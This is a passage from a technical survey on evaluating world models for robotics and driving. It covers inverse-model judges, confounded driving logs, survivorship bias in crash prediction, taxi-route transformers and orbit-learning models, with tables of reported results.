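Inverse models can also have low training error and still be useless for control. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of AoE that predicted the gripper's movement directly in three-dimensional space. Its training loss was 0.026, compared with 0.047 for the version that predicts positions in the picture, although the two losses measure different quantities and aren't strictly comparable. The three-dimensional version had about twice the error on validation data, and its actions succeeded in 0.0% of attempts on unseen tasks, compared with 29.2% for the picture-based version. Zhao and colleagues explain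 that it had memorised the coordinate systems of its training environments. The same movement has different coordinates if another laboratory measures from a different point, while its position in the picture can be read from the image.

### When the teacher is also the judge

The video models were both trained and scored using AoE, which raises two problems. A video model might learn to produce images that raise its score without becoming more accurate. AoE's own errors also affect every score. With sensor noise added to recorded videos, AoE's actions never succeeded, while replaying the true actions worked 83.8% of the time, so even a perfect video model would have failed that test.

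To check the first problem, Zhao and colleagues kept the WAN2.2 videos and replaced AoE with two other inverse models, VERA's Jacobian model and DreamGen's inverse model. The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changes to the lighting, camera position and other features.

| Inverse model | Recorded video | Generated, without VITA | Generated, with VITA |
|---|---|---|---|
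| AoE | 47.0 | 0.5 | 29.9 |
| VERA | 55.5 | 1.8 | 26.8 |
| DreamGen | 54.8 | 0.9 | 30.8 |

The improvement is about as large with each inverse model, so the video model had not merely learned AoE's quirks. But the other two inverse models had trained on data from the test environments, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such a model may compensate for distorted images. The before-and-after comparison also covers only changed surroundings, not unseen tasks. For RoboTwin's unseen tasks, they report the other inverse models' scores only with VITA. On the hard setting of those tasks, the same videos scored 40.4% with AoE and 66.7% with VERA's inverse model, a 26-point gap due entirely to the choice of inverse model.

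Two other results don't use an inverse model as the judge. With VITA, the share of WAN2.2's videos that people rated plausible rose from 75% to 88%. The VITA loss also helped FastWAM, a world-action model that outputs its own commands and generates no images while acting. Its success on unseen LIBERO tasks rose from 11.2% to 23.6%, while the same amount of extra training without VITA gave 11.5%. Together with the table, these results make it much more likely that VITA improved the predictions than that it exploited weaknesses in AoE, though the exact percentages still depend on the judge.

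### Judging without an inverse model

*KineBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should avoid inverse models, because a failure may come from the inverse model instead of the video. Its program finds the gripper in each frame, estimates its distance from the camera, and fits the manufacturer's 3D model of the gripper to the image. This gives the gripper's position and orientation in each frame, and a simulated robot then follows them.

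The comparison inverse model misplaced the gripper by about 10 cm on seven tasks it had not trained on. KineBench's method was off by 1.5 to 3 cm, and by about 1 cm when given the true depths, so most of its error came from estimating depth. An inspector can trace errors to individual steps this way, which is hard inside a single network.

The method gets the gripper's orientation wrong by about 10 degrees, too much for precise work, and it needs a clear view of the gripper. Fitting a rigid shape also smooths out small flaws in the video, which may hide some errors. The method outperformed an inverse model, but that model had learned from only 1,000 trajectories. Zhao and colleagues compared AoE with a geometric method on 300 recorded examples where replay had worked and the gripper was visible. AoE succeeded in 93.7% and the geometric method in 92.0%, but on generated video they succeeded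 in only 2.0% and 3.0%. The case against inverse models is therefore strongest for those with narrow training, and the low success rates on generated video aren't an artefact of using an inverse model.

WorldSimProbe shows that a narrow inverse model can become unreliable for evaluating generated videos when the movements are unfamiliar. Co and colleagues tested an inverse model on correct videos taken straight from a simulator, so any error came from the model. Its error was 3.1 times as high for the movements of a half-trained policy as for expert movements, and 5.6 times as high for movements from a different task. Its scores for generated videos followed human judgements fairly well on expert movements (a rank correlation of 0.76) but poorly on unfamiliar ones (0.28).

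Co and colleagues instead compared how the pixels of the robot's arm moved in the generated video and in a simulator that received the same commands. This measure agreed with human judgments almost as well on unfamiliar movements (0.75) as on expert ones (0.80). It requires a trustworthy simulation of the scene, which a learned model is often meant to replace.

### Good-looking video and useful video

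WorldArena (Shang et al.) tested how well the quality of a model's videos predicts its usefulness. It combined 16 measures, including sharpness, smoothness of motion and depth accuracy, into one score for each of 14 models. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings. WorldArena also tested six of the models on two practical uses. The score's correlation was 0.600 with how well a policy learned from a model's generated data, and only 0.360 with how well the model planned a robot's actions.

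Six models are too few for precise correlations, and the planning test used an inverse model to extract the actions, so some failures may come from the inverse model rather than the video models. The absolute success rates are clearer. The best of the six planners succeeded in about 20% of attempts at each of two tasks, while an ordinary policy trained on real data succeeded in 77% and 66%. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds tests with touch sensing, reinforcement learning inside the world model, and real robots.

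Even a practical test can hide differences between models if it uses only familiar actions. Co and colleagues generated training data for one task with three video models, then trained a policy on each set. The three policies succeeded between 78% and 86% of the time on standard movements, but 53%, 34% and 21% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The more accurate a video model's predictions were for unusual actions, the more often its policy succeeded on unfamiliar movements.

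## Models that predict well for the wrong reasons

A forward model can predict every recorded transition correctly and still be wrong about its environment. Researchers usually test a model on held-out transitions, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. This test can't distinguish two models whose predictions differ only in situations missing from that source. Suppose a delivery robot's brake light comes on whenever it brakes. One forward model predicts a stop from the brake command, and another predicts it from the light. Both are right about every recorded transition, but if the bulb fails, only the first will still predict the stop.

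Two such models are observationally equivalent, meaning that no amount of data from the same source can tell them apart. The expected test error is

Σ d(s) × b(a|s) × error(s,a)

where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s and b(a|s) is the behaviour policy. If the policy never takes an action in some state, b is zero there, and the model's error for that action adds nothing to the total. A larger test set only measures the same sum more precisely.

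### Hard braking on icy roads

A hidden cause, like the ice in cell 3 of the corridor, can also make a model wrong about actions that appear in the data thousands of times. Suppose half the roads in a driving log are icy. Drivers brake gently on ice and stop in time 30% of the time. On dry roads they brake hard and stop in time 95% of the time. The log records the braking and the outcome but not the ice, so a forward model trained on it matches the log perfectly when it predicts that hard braking works 95% of the time.

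An agent that relies on this model will brake hard everywhere. If hard braking on ice works only 10% of the time, the agent's success rate is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525

The drivers stopped in time in 62.5% of cases, so the agent does worse than the people it learned from. The ice is a confounder because it affects both the choice of action and its outcome. In causal notation, p(stop | hard) = 0.95 is the success rate when drivers chose to brake hard, and p(stop | do(hard)) = 0.525 is the rate when somebody imposes hard braking regardless of road conditions.

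A small experiment would reveal the difference. If engineers command hard braking 40 times on a test track with the same mix of surfaces, the model will predict 38 successes, but only about 21 attempts will succeed. The result would show that the model is wrong, but not why.

A sensor that detects ice would help to find the cause, but the model also needs examples of hard braking on ice, and the log contains none. To collect some, a signal on a test track could tell drivers, one time in ten, to do the opposite of what they intended. Without the sensor, the model would then predict a success rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5% for hard braking, which is still far too high. With the sensor, it can learn both success rates, 95% on dry roads and 10% on ice. Weighting them by how common each surface is gives the correct 52.5%.

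Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the model can manage without the sensor if the log includes the intended action. In the example, drivers intend to brake gently only on ice, so the intention carries the missing information:

p(stop | do(hard)) = Σ p(intention) × p(stop | intention, hard)

This again gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525. The random reversals are still necessary because without them, no driver who intended to brake gently would brake hard.

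Rezende and colleagues examined models that, like MuZero's, predict a reward from a starting state and a list of actions, skipping the observations in between. In their example, a visit to a forest leads to a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns nothing. If the agent that collected the data hugged only teddies, the model predicts a reward of 1 for visiting the forest and hugging, although hugging whichever bear appears would earn 0.25 on average. A planner using this model would choose the forest over staying at home, which earns 0.6, even though the best forest policy averages only 0.5.

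They also calculated what such a model would learn from each of 500 random behaviour policies. The better the policy, the more the model overestimated the achievable reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) concludes that these models are not robust to a change of behaviour policy. Rezende and colleagues say that MuZero has some features that reduce the problem.

An inverse model trained on the original driving log has a related fault. When the desired outcome is that the car stops in time, it returns "hard" with probability 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76. As with the hurried step on the slippery floor, the label is correct, but following it on ice would be a mistake. If the model's input shows whether the road is icy, it returns "gentle" on ice with certainty, even when the desired outcome is a crash, because the drivers always braked gently there. It would never return pumping the brakes,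 even if that worked better on ice.

### Driving models that imagine safe endings

Real driving logs have a similar gap, because drivers nearly always avoid a collision. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects models that generate video from a camera image and the car's planned path. The researchers chose 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision and started the models half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. Most often, the generated car left its planned path. In other videos, the car stopped getting closer to the other vehicle, or that vehicle vanished.

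The researchers' own model, trained on both routine driving and accident videos, generated a collision in 86% of the scenes. Its video quality on routine driving was similar to or better than that of the other two models, so a quality score would not have revealed this large difference in how the models handle danger.

The new model had trained on other clips from the same accident collection, but it is unlikely to have generated collisions mainly because it associated that style of footage with crashes. It generated a collision in only 8% of 50 safe clips from the collection. That false alarm rate would still be far too high for everyday driving, but on 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset, the rate was at most 1%.

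The missing collisions also affected the choice of action. In six trials, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy, and a program compared the results that each model generated for braking and for continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, the program chose to brake in 30% of cases with Vista and in every case with the new model. Before the dummy started to cross, the program chose to brake unnecessarily in no cases with Vista and in 10% with the new model.

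The missing data can come from simulators as well as accident videos. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous driving from a simulator, where agents can try unsafe actions without hurting anyone.

### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a city's layout from directions alone. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the starting point, the destination and directions such as "north" or "southwest", and the models learned to predict the next direction. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes computed with varied distances, and a third random walks.

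All three models nearly always predicted a legal turn, but this is weak evidence that they had an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore introduced two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after routes that end in different states. For the distinction test, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

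| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied costs | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Detours had a similar effect. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its routes when no turns were replaced, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones. When they replaced half, it completed none. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% with three quarters of its turns replaced at random, and 51% when the replacements were the legal turns it had rated least likely.

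The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from having learned Manhattan's street map.

Results improved when Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random. Adding a forward model that predicted the transformer's next latent state from the current one and the next turn raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. A transformer trained to predict several turns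 at once also completed 95% of routes with these detours, but scored 0.64 for compression.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenged the claim that the random-walk model's internal map was incoherent. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then altered the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model chose the correct turn from the new position, compared with 8% when they used the codes of random intersections. So the model had learned where the intersections were and used this information to choose turns.

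Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the model's illegal turns to losing track of the taxi's position. The model's codes for thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the code for the current intersection weakens. Another intersection's code can then become stronger than the correct one, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. When the researchers strengthened the correct code, success on difficult detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

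The compression test had detected a real weakness but not its cause. Beckmann and colleagues could correctly identify the shared intersection from the activations in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, yet 94 pairs failed the test. The original conclusion holds up better for models trained on shortest routes. In one such model, the researchers could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

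### Ellipses or forces

Planetary orbits are a clearer example of two rules that fit the same data. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, while Newton explained it by a gravitational force that depends on mass and distance. Both give the same path for a single planet moving around a fixed sun.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. After further training on 1% of the true forces on planets in our own solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

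They also trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One of them was

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. This formula doesn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

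Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea in a setting much like the corridor, a line of five positions where the only moves are left, stay and right. The transformer always predicted a legal move. They then trained it on small sets of examples in which each position had a random label, 0 or 1, and checked how it labelled new sequences of moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences that end in the same position, and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

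*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model's design explains much of its failure. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

They then varied how many past positions the transformer received. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse. The model with 100 positions predicted future positions more accurately, so somebody choosing by prediction error would have picked the model that represented the force less well.

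The difference would matter if a spacecraft fired its engine halfway round an orbit. Soon after the engine stopped, a model that used the last two positions would be using only positions from the new orbit, while one that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 would still be using some from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their task was also easier than the original because every sun had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The probes also don't show that either model uses the information they detected.

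### From sequence models to agents

The taxi and orbit models are sequence models, not reinforcement-learning agents, because they don't choose actions to earn a reward. The orbit data contain no actions, and the taxi model predicts the next turn in a route, so it is closer to an imitation of the behaviour policy than to a forward model. Its mistakes on detours therefore don't show that an agent trained to reach destinations would make the same ones. Such an agent could also discover a mistake by acting on it.

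The problem with held-out accuracy does carry over to forward models, because they also learn from recorded sequences. The value of varied data carries over too. The taxi model learned more about Manhattan from random walks than from efficient routes, and the braking model learned from random reversals what was missing from careful drivers' data.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes that the agent is competent and observes the full state. A taxi model that fails after detours lacks that competence, and a driving agent that can't detect ice doesn't observe the full state.

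### Tests beyond held-out error

No single test detects all of these failures.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out transitions | errors in familiar situations | errors that the data source never exposes |
| Imposed actions | effects of a hidden cause | errors in situations outside the trials |
| Changed dynamics | rules that hold only under the old conditions | errors about anything that did not change |
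| Same state, different histories | one state treated as several | several states treated as one |
| Different states | several states treated as one | one state treated as several |
| New tasks | knowledge that the model cannot reuse | errors that do not affect those tasks |
| Repeated training | features that the data do not determine | errors that the data cause every time |

Imposing an action works only if the trials cover the conditions that matter. If engineers tested hard braking only on a dry track, it would succeed in about 38 of 40 trials, and they would conclude that the model was right. Researchers can also intervene on other inputs, for example by disconnecting the robot's brake light or, as Zhao and colleagues did, by replacing recorded images with generated ones.

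A fair test of changed dynamics must give the model some evidence of the change, because no model could predict a barrier that somebody put in the corridor overnight. The test would let the model observe a few blocked moves, then check that the model predicts the barrier correctly and that its predictions for the rest of the corridor haven't changed. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes tasks of this kind, in which a person or an AI model must detect that the rules of a grid world have changed. Other tasks involve planning or filling in hidden parts of the final scene. The researchers gave the 129 tasks to 517 people and five AI models, and found clear gaps between the two groups.

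Both tests of states are needed, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would pass the first perfectly and fail the second. The code that merged every third cell in the nine-cell ring would do the same, provided the second test compared cells that share a code. Both tests also require knowing the true states, which is easy for a street map but hard for a kitchen.

Transfer to a new task is closer to what people usually want from a world model. Vafa and colleagues retrained several models of the board game Othello on new tasks, such as identifying which player had more pieces. Models that scored better on the tests of states generally learned these tasks better. But a failure to transfer may come from the retraining rather than the original model. In the orbit study, the comparison model showed that the examples were sufficient, but it did not show that retraining would have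 brought out everything the transformer already represented.

A less demanding check is to train a model several times and compare the results. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well a linear transformation with a constant offset could convert the latent states from one training run into those from another. The average R² was 0.96 for world2vec, 0.88 for TD-MPC2 and 0.43 for DreamerV3, so an interpretation of DreamerV3's latent states in one run may not hold in another. LeWorldModel had the highest agreement, 0.995, even though its predictions one second ahead had an R² of zero.
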